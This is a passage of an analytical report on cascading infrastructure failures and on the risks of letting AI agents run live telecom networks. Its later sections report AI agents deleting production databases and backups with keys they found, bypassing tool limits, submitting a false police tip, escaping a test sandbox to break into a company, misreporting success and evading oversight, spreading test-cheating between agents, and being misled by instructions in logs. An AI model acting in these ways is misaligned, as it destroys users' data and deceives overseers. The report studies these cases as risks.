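| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid | |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | |

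The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for those still connected. High voltage can damage equipment, so protection devices disconnected more plants. Many small rooftop solar systems also switched off. The three large losses totaled 2,010 megawatts, only about 6% of the 31,538 megawatts of demand that Digital Substation says the two countries lost.

Spain's voltage limit left little room for error. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, so the highest permitted voltage was at most 5 kilovolts below the level at which plants could disconnect. The panel also found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

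The grid's automatic emergency plan disconnected customers to match the falling supply. This is the right response to a shortage, but it could not stop a collapse that high voltage had started. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

More automation might have helped. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and the rules did not specify how quickly conventional plants should respond to a voltage change. The devices that disconnected plants were automatic, while much of the equipment that could have lowered the voltage was manual. Automatic voltage control would need careful tuning, though, because many plants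 correcting the same voltage at once could overshoot, as ARPANET's nodes did.

### Phones, emergency calls and radar

Immediately after the blackout, Cloudflare measured internet traffic about 60% below the previous week's level in Spain and about 50% below it in Portugal. Within five hours, traffic was down about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal. These figures overstate the damage to the networks, because home routers and computers had also lost power. But the further fall during the afternoon is consistent with batteries running out at mobile sites.

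Those batteries last a few hours, Héctor Esteban of the Polytechnic University of Valencia told Science Media Centre Spain (2025). He added that even when a base station is working, all the other equipment between sender and receiver needs power too. Some people in Portugal had no phone or internet service for several hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*.

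The blackout affected phone companies on the same failed grid very differently. Kehoe (2025) reports in *From Vulnerability to Resilience* that strong backup power markedly limited the outage at one Portuguese mobile operator, while service widely collapsed at another with limited backup. Portugal's regulator found that access to the emergency number, 112, was "severely restricted" from fixed lines but continued wherever at least one mobile network was working, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). One well-protected network could therefore carry emergency calls for other companies' customers within its range.

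Grid operators and their regional coordination centres stayed in contact by direct calls, email and a shared alert system, according to Power Peak Digest. Air traffic control had more trouble. Spain's provider, ENAIRE, had generators that could run its control centres for up to four days, but its links to radars and radio transmitters depended on telecom companies, which the blackout affected.

Portugal had its supply back at 0:22 the next morning and Spain at 4:00, almost 16 hours after the collapse. Spain now plans to require enough batteries to maintain mobile coverage for 75% of the population for four hours, starting with 50%, according to *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). Four hours is about a quarter of the time Spain took to restore power fully, although many areas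 had power again sooner. The draft rules also include requirements to keep 112 calls working and prioritise some traffic in a crisis, according to the Spanish regulator, CNMC (2026).

### Why two networks can collapse abruptly

Telecom depended on the grid in April 2025, but a telecom failure did not cause the grid to fail. Two networks that each need the other to keep working can collapse much more suddenly. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues described the mathematics of this kind of collapse in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010).

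In their model, each node in one network, such as a power station, is paired with a node in the other, such as a communications centre. If either fails, so does its partner. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest group of working nodes in its own network. Suppose a storm destroys some power stations. The communications centres paired with them fail, which cuts off other centres. Those centres fail too, along with the power stations paired with them. The damage passes back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

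The result depends on *p*, the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and *k*, the average number of links per node. For a single network with random links, the share *P* that keeps working satisfies

*P* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kP*)).

The term *e*^(−*kP*) is the chance that none of a node's links lead to the working group. In a pair of similar networks, a node needs such a connection and so does its partner, so the bracket appears twice:

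*P* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kP*))².

With four links per node, these formulas give the following results.

| Nodes left after the initial damage | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

Between 62% and 61%, the single network loses one more percentage point of service, while the pair loses all it has left. An operator who watched the pair decline to 46% would have little warning that it was close to total failure. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few very well-connected hubs, which normally withstand random damage better than others, become more fragile when they depend on another network, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node and fail when that node does.

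The main criticism is that real dependencies are partial and have backups. A base station without grid power has hours of battery life, and a power station without a data link can often keep running. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in another 2010 paper that the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali and colleagues modelled how electricity flows and how communications help operators control it. Closer ties between the two networks made the system less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case.

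The Iberian blackout fits the critics' view better. The sudden collapse happened entirely within the power grid, and telecom service then declined over hours. The model is more relevant to a long blackout, because once the batteries run out, each network may need the other to restart.

### Data centres that left the grid together

Customers, like generators, can destabilize a grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power, which surprised the grid's operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* how two kinds of ordinary automation combined to cause the switch.

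A lightning arrester had failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Many faults on power lines are temporary, so automatic switches tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. This fault was permanent, and the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protection equipment cleared each one within 0.07 seconds, but nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

Data centres normally run on batteries during such a dip and return to the grid once the voltage recovers. But after repeated dips, typically three in one minute, many switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC (2025) called this approach "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

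This synchronized error happened without a faulty update like Cloudflare's or a central command. Each data centre successfully protected its own computers. In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the sites disconnected together because companies had copied designs from site to site. NERC did find variety in the equipment, but this gave little protection because the counting rule could work with different designs.

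NERC's timings also show how much the exact setting mattered. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so the rule would never have triggered with a limit of five. A higher limit, however, exposes the data centre to more disturbances before it moves to a steadier supply.

The grid itself remained stable in 2024. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 7% above normal until operators switched off equipment that was supporting it. A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when another line failed in Northern Virginia. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected, and the resulting rise in voltage led others using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. Its operators restored the balance between supply and demand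 within nine minutes.

The second wave spread through the same loop as the Iberian blackout, except that customers, rather than power plants, disconnected. It did not cause a blackout, partly because the lost demand was less than 4% of PJM's total at the time. AI did not contribute to either Virginia event as a controller, but it is one reason data centres are growing rapidly in number and size.

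### What NERC has done since 2024

In its January 2025 review of the 2024 event, NERC asked whether it should regulate large electricity users at all. It then sent the industry recommendations, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked procedures for dealing with data centres. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a stronger alert issued in May 2026, set out seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as collecting data centres' protection settings, studying what would happen if many disconnected together, and installing devices that record faults. The companies had to report their progress, but the actions were not mandatory.

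Binding rules for data centres and similar users are on the way. Six days before the second Virginia event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, gave NERC until 31 December to file its first standards for them (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). The proposed standards passed NERC's final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

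These first standards do not yet address the central problem. PJM says they will not set the minimum dips in voltage or frequency that a data centre must ride through, and it expects such requirements in 2027. Texas's ride-through rules took effect earlier, in August 2026, according to Savalia.

The draft that passed the ballot would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. An earlier draft started at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. The higher threshold spares smaller companies the expense, but it would not cover thirty sites of 49 megawatts each, which together would use 1,470 megawatts, nearly as much as the grid lost in 2024.

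### When network control depends on the same grid

The data centres in Virginia kept computing after they disconnected from the grid, so a mobile network's control software would probably have kept working if it had been running in one of them. The danger is that a backup supply could fail to start or run out of fuel. If a main controller and its spare share a grid, a power cut makes both need their backups at the same moment, and a fault common to both backup supplies could then take down both controllers.

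Power at the data centre is also of limited use if the lines to the base stations are down, as ENAIRE found with its radars. A controller cut off in this way might mistake base stations it cannot reach for broken ones and tell their neighbours to transmit at higher power to fill the gaps, which would drain the neighbours' batteries sooner. It may also lack measurements from the grid. S&P Global reports that the Iberian blackout disabled some of the Spanish grid operator's measuring equipment.

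AI could also make the batteries last longer. A controller that detected a blackout could switch off the radio bands that add capacity and keep the ones that give coverage. If this halved a site's power use, a four-hour battery would last eight hours. Each base station would need to store this plan locally and start it without instructions, since the link to the controller might fail first.

Restarting everything after a long blackout is harder. Crews repairing the grid need phones, the phone network may need its control software to reconnect millions of customers in an orderly way, and the data centre running that software needs either grid power or a fuel delivery, which someone has to arrange by phone. Operators can break this circular dependency by keeping a way to start the phone network without the control software, but they would have to rehearse it with the software switched off to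 know that it works.

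## AI agents with control of live systems

The programs behind the outages described so far followed steps that programmers had written. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and some companies now let agents change systems that customers are using. Agents have been involved in an interruption at AWS and have deleted companies' data. None of the cases below happened in a telecom network, and all were far smaller than the AWS and Microsoft outages above, but they show what can go wrong when an agent can make changes as well as recommend them.

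### The Kiro interruption at AWS

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This account came from four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder. One source said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

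Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It called the interruption brief and extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customers contacted the company about it. The newspaper also reported a second incident, which several employees had confirmed. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false".

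Both explanations of the December interruption could be true. Amazon didn't deny in its reply that Kiro made the change. The access controls allowed the deletion, and Kiro, by the newspaper's account, chose to carry it out. An engineer with the same access could have done the same, but would probably have hesitated before deleting something that customers were using. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which guards against bad choices by both people and agents.

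A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. "Gen-AI assisted changes" could also mean code that an AI tool helped write and a person then installed, which is a different risk from an agent changing a live system by itself.

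### Deleted databases

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. The agent was part of the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. Smith's blog post *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) names the company as PocketOS. Smith says the agent found an access key during a routine task, used it to reach the live database and deleted the backups too. If so, the backups had a common-mode fault, because anyone who could delete the database could also delete its backups.

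Another agent, running on Claude Opus 5, destroyed a live database in July after mistaking it for a test version. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). In a third case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a television show's finished season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

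*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and we can't calculate a failure rate from its count without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

AI agents can mistake a live system for a test. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Such confusion is a particular danger for telecom operators, because an agent may try a change on a digital twin, which engineers deliberately make similar to the live network, before applying it to the network itself. The more accurate the twin, the easier it is to confuse the two. Giving the agent separate passwords for each would help, because a command meant for the twin would then fail on the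 live network.

### What tests show about agents in network operations

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 papers, standards and other records on the use of language models to run networks and computer systems. It found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but substantially less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run a whole control loop.

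They describe an agent's authority by the tools it can use to read information, the tools it can use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. For example, if a service slows down after a software update, an agent with little authority would look up recent changes and search the logs. With more authority, it could draft an instruction to restore the old version. With still more, it could carry out the instruction after passing the checks, starting with a small part of the system. An operator moving to Level 4 needs stronger evidence at each step, but the available evidence gets weaker.

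Bilal and colleagues also warn against reading too much into tests of single parts. A program that checks network configurations may have a long record of success, but that does not show that an agent can use it properly. Likewise, an agent's success on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, does not show that it is safe to deploy.

An agent can have a high success rate and still make many unneeded changes. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alarms, of which 20 come from a crashed controller and 980 from ordinary congestion. The agent recognizes each kind 95% of the time and restarts the controller whenever it diagnoses a crash. It will make 19 necessary restarts and 49 unnecessary ones, so 72% of its restarts will interrupt a working controller. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the fault that calls for drastic action is rare. A useful test would therefore count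 harmful and unneeded changes separately from successful repairs.

Agents do not always report their results honestly either. Transluce, an AI research organization, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that about 2% of sessions had severe cases of misrepresented success, and about 2% had severe cases of evading oversight. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The rate may differ in network operations, but at 2%, an operator running 1,000 sessions a day would have about 20 in which an agent seriously misrepresented its success.

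Agents may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, so tests may exaggerate some dangers. Telling an agent what the test was measuring changed the results significantly, and a wrong description shifted them in the opposite direction from a correct one. Telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. An operator testing an agent on a digital twin would still need to compare the results with the agent's behaviour on the real network, because the agent could do worse there than in the test.

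### How agents fail

A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch when it comes with a convincing explanation. A conventional alarm displays a code that an engineer has to interpret. An agent can link the same code to a recent software update, explain how the update could have caused the fault and propose reversing it. If the update only coincided with the fault, the explanation may still persuade a busy reviewer. Similar coincidences misled experienced engineers at Cloudflare and AWS.

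Agents also work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models reached restricted data, exploited a basic software flaw, got around limits in one of their own tools or submitted sensitive forms. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

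One of these actions was a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The instructions led the model to a real police form. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The tip went unnoticed for two months, and an agent in control of a network could make many changes in that time.

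In a more serious case, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, when two of the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. TM Forum's *The AI did not “go rogue”* argues that an agent needs no malice to do such damage, only a goal, the necessary skills and a boundary weaker than its designers believe. In its hypothetical example, an agent told to reduce congestion as quickly as possible might use capacity that an emergency service needs. The agent would still score well on a test that measured only congestion.

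An agent's slower decisions make it more likely to act on old information. For a rough estimate, suppose a relevant condition, such as which of two servers is active, changes at random about once every ten minutes. A program that acts a tenth of a second after measuring has about a 0.02% chance of acting on an outdated reading. An agent that spends two minutes searching logs and planning has about an 18% chance (1 − *e*^(−0.2)). As in the AWS race, a second check just before acting would remove most of the risk.

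Text in logs can mislead an AI agent even when it would not affect ordinary monitoring software, which searches for particular codes and ignores the rest. A language model reads everything as language, so it may treat a sentence in a log as an instruction. Bilal and colleagues list this kind of manipulation among the main security threats, along with tampering with the evidence an agent relies on. Even without an attacker, an outdated repair manual or a mistaken note from another agent can have the same effect.

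When several agents run a system, an agent also cannot easily tell whether another agent's action was a mistake or a deliberate choice. It should reverse a mistake, but reversing a deliberate choice starts a conflict between the agents. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro imagines a slow database at 2:17 a.m. A performance agent doubles the database's capacity, a cost agent treats the extra capacity as waste and starts removing it, and a routing agent sends more traffic through the database. The database is down by 2:19, and no agent has logged an error.

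The mechanism is the same as in conflicts between radio controllers. Vaccaro supports his argument with three outages from 2025, including those at AWS and Cloudflare, but all three involved ordinary automation. They show that correct actions can together cause an outage, but they don't show that AI agents are more prone to this than other programs. Cisco also sells tools for monitoring such interactions.

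### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can pick up bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

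Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which the system marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record cheated too. A likely reason is that agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not say whether the system had accepted the code, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One warning reduced this number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once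 the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was told to cheat in every round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. If 30% of agents cheat and are scattered at random, about 88% of agents will have at least one cheating neighbour (1 − 0.7⁶). However, differences between the problems may explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%, because on another problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

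In a telecom network, the closest equivalent would be an agent that clears an alarm without repairing the fault, for example by raising the alarm's threshold. If the ticket system then marks the case as solved, other agents that consult old tickets may copy the method. The agents would then be making the same error without any central command, and staff would lose the alarms they need to discover it. The problem would be worse if the system closed each case within a minute, because a warning from an honest agent would usually arrive after the method had been accepted.

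But the study's percentages don't apply to network control. All the tasks were programming problems with no honest way to pass, while most network faults have a real repair. In most of the experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The effect of seeing a cheat also largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. In that experiment, 39% of agents whose predecessors had seen a cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of the rest.

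Networks also provide evidence that the programming tests lacked, because a customer whose phone still doesn't work will complain even if the ticket is marked resolved. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. A telecom operator could do this by having separate equipment place a test call before the system closes a case.

### The case for letting agents run networks

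Operators have to weigh these failures against the ones people cause. TM Forum attributes most outages to human error during changes, and agents don't get tired or skip familiar steps. They can also search far more records than a person can. Despite his warning, Vaccaro expects agents to speed up responses, make better use of equipment and reduce work for staff.

Hugging Face's response to the break-in is a good example of that speed. According to TM Forum, AI-assisted monitoring helped detect the intrusion, and the company then used agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. Some commercial models rejected the requests because they could not distinguish the investigation from an attack, so the company used a model running on its own equipment. However, the agents were used for investigation, where Bilal and colleagues found the evidence for agents to be strongest.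 We can learn less from this case about whether an agent should be allowed to change a network.

The operators' results have a similar limit. Deutsche Telekom's faster response times and T-Mobile's count of antenna adjustments are self-reported, and they measure only how quickly the systems acted and how much they did. To show that agents reduce outages, an operator would need to compare the hours of service customers lost in similar regions with and without agents, preferably as counted by an outside party.

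Even that comparison could miss the rare failures that matter most. Suppose engineers' mistakes cause an average of ten site-hours of downtime a month in a network of 5,000 sites, where a site-hour is one site down for one hour. An agent cuts this to two site-hours a month, but about once in ten years it makes a bad change to every site it can reach, and repairs take four hours. The table shows the site-hours lost over ten years, again with invented numbers.

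| | Engineers | Agent that can reach all 5,000 sites | Agent that can reach 100 sites at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine mistakes | 1,200 | 240 | 240 |
| One wide failure | 0 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Total | 1,200 | 20,240 | 640 |

The unrestricted agent loses about 17 times as much service as the engineers, yet a three-year trial would have a 74% chance of including no wide failure and so showing only the improvement. The restricted agent loses less service than the engineers even if its rare failure happens. That failure would have to reach 240 sites, just under 5% of the network, for the two to lose the same amount.

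The first column favours the engineers by counting no wide failures for them, although people cause these too. A single maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres in 2021. If engineers made one such mistake in ten years, with the same effect as the agent's, their total would rise to 21,200 site-hours, and even the unrestricted agent's total would be slightly lower. The choice would then depend mainly on whether agents or engineers cause wide failures more often, which can't be determined from their records of routine mistakes.

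## Many operators, few model suppliers

Competing operators can end up with AI agents that run on the same language model, because they buy network software from the same vendors, and several vendors get their models from outside AI companies. A flaw in such a model would be a common-mode fault shared by operators with separate equipment, staff and power supplies. None of the outages described so far began this way, so the evidence for this risk comes from product announcements and experiments on how often models fail together.

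### Which models run network software

The Finnish equipment maker Nokia uses at least two outside models. In June 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced six agents for Nokia's fault-management software, all built on Google's Gemini models. One coordinates the others, one sorts alarms, and another recommends repairs. Engineers approve critical fixes, but the design allows low-risk ones to go ahead without approval. Nokia planned to launch the first two in September and add the rest through 2027.

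Nokia's other model is Anthropic's Claude, according to AWS's *Intent-Based Nokia Network Slicing Powered by Amazon Bedrock*. Network slicing divides one physical network into several virtual ones, such as a faster one for ambulance crews. Claude estimates new radio settings for each slice, and Nokia's management software sends them to base stations with no manual step. The system's agents reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers a choice of models. AWS does not name any operator using the system on a live network.

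Ericsson also relies on Bedrock for agents that optimize radio networks, but its *Accelerating autonomous network optimization* does not name the model. Ericsson runs the agents as a single service for many operators and keeps each operator's data separate. It says its AI models are in use at more than 60 operators and 13 million sites, but those figures do not count customers of the new service. Vivo in Brazil is testing the service, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*. AT&T, Vodafone, Telstra and Swisscom use the automation platform that the service plugs into, though not necessarily the service itself.

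An Ericsson manager gave this reason for building other telecom AI tools on Bedrock: "We had to pick one, right?" (IEEE ComSoc, *Ericsson revamps its OSS/BSS with AI using Amazon Bedrock as a foundation*, 2025). Ericsson is also developing agents with the French company Mistral AI, which gives it a second source of models.

Cisco, which makes routers, adapts existing models to networking and calls the result its Deep Network Model. Barton (2026), in *Unifying Operations with Cisco Cloud Control and AI Canvas*, said that Cisco uses various models and that the selection will change over time, but did not name them. Cisco (2025) said that its collaboration products use Claude, Llama and GPT models. Its network tools may use the same ones, but that is a guess.

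The two large Chinese vendors have their own models. Huawei's telecom model is a version of its general Pangu model, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Launches Commercial AI Model for Telecom Industry* (2024). Yicai Global's *China's Huawei Releases First Telecom Foundation Model at MWC*, however, attributes a similar link to analysts. Huawei says China Mobile and several other leading operators use a system built on version 2.0. ZTE (2026) bases its network agents on its Nebula model.

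| Vendor and product | Language model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nokia, fault management | Gemini | Google Cloud |
| Nokia, network slicing | Claude | Amazon Bedrock |
| Ericsson, radio optimization service | Not named | Amazon Bedrock |
| Cisco, Deep Network Model | Adapted from existing models, not named | Not stated |
| Huawei, telecom model | Its own, probably Pangu | Not stated |
| ZTE, network agents | Its own, Nebula | Not stated |

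The best-documented overlap between vendors is in the cloud service, not the model. Nokia's slicing agents and Ericsson's radio agents both depend on Bedrock, so an outage there could stop both, even if they use different models. At least one model is also shared, since Deutsche Telekom's MINDR system and Nokia's fault-management agents both run on Gemini.

None of these announcements includes market share figures, and counting partnerships can't provide them, because a heavily advertised product may have few users. It is therefore unclear how many operators a fault in any one model would affect.

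### Four ways to lose many agents at once

The supplier's service can go down, and small failures of this kind already turn up in research. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) sent 90 requests to a Gemini model, and three got only server errors, even after three attempts each. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) lost 99 of the 2,000 tasks they sent to the model Grok 4.5, almost all because of rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send. Rate limits could be a particular problem for operators because when a storm damages several networks, all their agents need the model at the same time.

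An outage of the model alone should not cut off anyone's phone, because base stations can keep running on their existing settings. The outage is more serious if it stops an agent halfway through a change, leaving half a city's cells on new settings, or if the operator no longer has enough staff to do the agent's work.

A model update can change how agents behave at every operator that uses the model. An operator that introduces its own changes one region at a time is still exposed if the supplier replaces the model in all regions at once, much as Cloudflare's faulty file reached every server. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model changes, so engineers have to retest whatever the change affects. Operators can ask for a fixed, dated version of a model, but even careful users don't always do this. Tunctürk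 and colleagues note that they did not fix the versions of the GPT and Gemini models they tested, so anyone who repeats the experiment may get different versions.

Agents at different operators can also make the same mistake while the service is running normally. Suppose a router's manual gives an ambiguous instruction for handling a fault, and a model misreads it. Every agent built on that model may then send the wrong command when that fault occurs. If the fault occurred at random, these mistakes would be scattered over months. They would coincide only if something triggered the fault everywhere at once, such as a heatwave or a date that the router's software handles badly.

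Finally, a law or a dispute can cut operators off from a supplier. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, an operator with military contracts might have to check whether any of its network tools depend on Claude, even though the designation was not about phone networks. That could be hard if vendors don't name their models. ZTE says its customers can replace Nebula with an open model such as DeepSeek without changing the rest of the software. This would speed up an emergency replacement, but if Pan and colleagues are right, the operator would still have to repeat its tests.

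### What one shared failure in ten does

Suppose that a main controller and its backup each fail on one occasion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one occasion in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Engineers allow for shared causes with the beta-factor method, in which β is the share of each controller's failures that also disable the other. If each controller fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

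β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*².

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With β at 10%, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so both controllers fail together about once in 9,900 decisions. An operator that makes 1,000 decisions a day would expect a double failure about every ten days, compared with once in nearly three years if the controllers failed independently.

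| Share of failures in common | Two controllers both fail | Three controllers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 |

A third controller makes a complete failure a thousand times rarer if failures are independent, but it makes almost no difference if 10% of failures are shared. The operator would then gain far more by reducing the shared portion to 1%, which would make a failure of both original controllers about nine times rarer.

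### How often models fail together

Separately written versions of the same program can fail on the same inputs, though engineers once hoped their mistakes would differ. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of a missile-defence program (conventional software, not AI), which students at two universities had written independently. Each version ran the same million tests, and most failed on fewer than one in a thousand. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, far more than chance would explain.

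Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a similar test on AI agents. In 18,000 tasks, one agent did part of the work and handed it to another, and fixed rules scored each agent's result. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 36.3% of tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6%. In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did.

Using a different model for one of the agents reduced this overlap, but it was still about 79% when the model came from another vendor. Bhardwaj and colleagues had expected a model from a different vendor to help more than a different model from the same vendor, but it didn't reliably do so.

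Some of this overlap has causes other than the models' shared weaknesses. If the first agent hands over bad work, the second may fail because of it. But the failures of two agents on the same model also overlapped by about 84% in a design that replaced the handoff with a two-of-three quorum. The tasks were hard enough that each agent failed more than a third of them, and any model may fail a very hard task. Failures could overlap much less among controllers that fail once in 1,000 occasions.

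Different models can also make the same mistake, which matters when several agents vote. If three agents give three different wrong answers, there is no majority and the system can stop and ask for help, but if all three give the same wrong answer, the system will act on it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two of Meta's Llama models, one probably adapted from a close relative of the other, agreed 97% of the time. If adapted models generally inherit errors like this, Cisco's networking model may share some errors with other products built on the same base model, despite Cisco's further training.

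When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An operator that chose those two for variety would have got almost no variety. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so an operator that picks the two most accurate models may get less independence than it expects.

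*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it seems, because forecasters can miss together simply because the future is uncertain. If three models all gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors would match on every toss even though none of the models was flawed.

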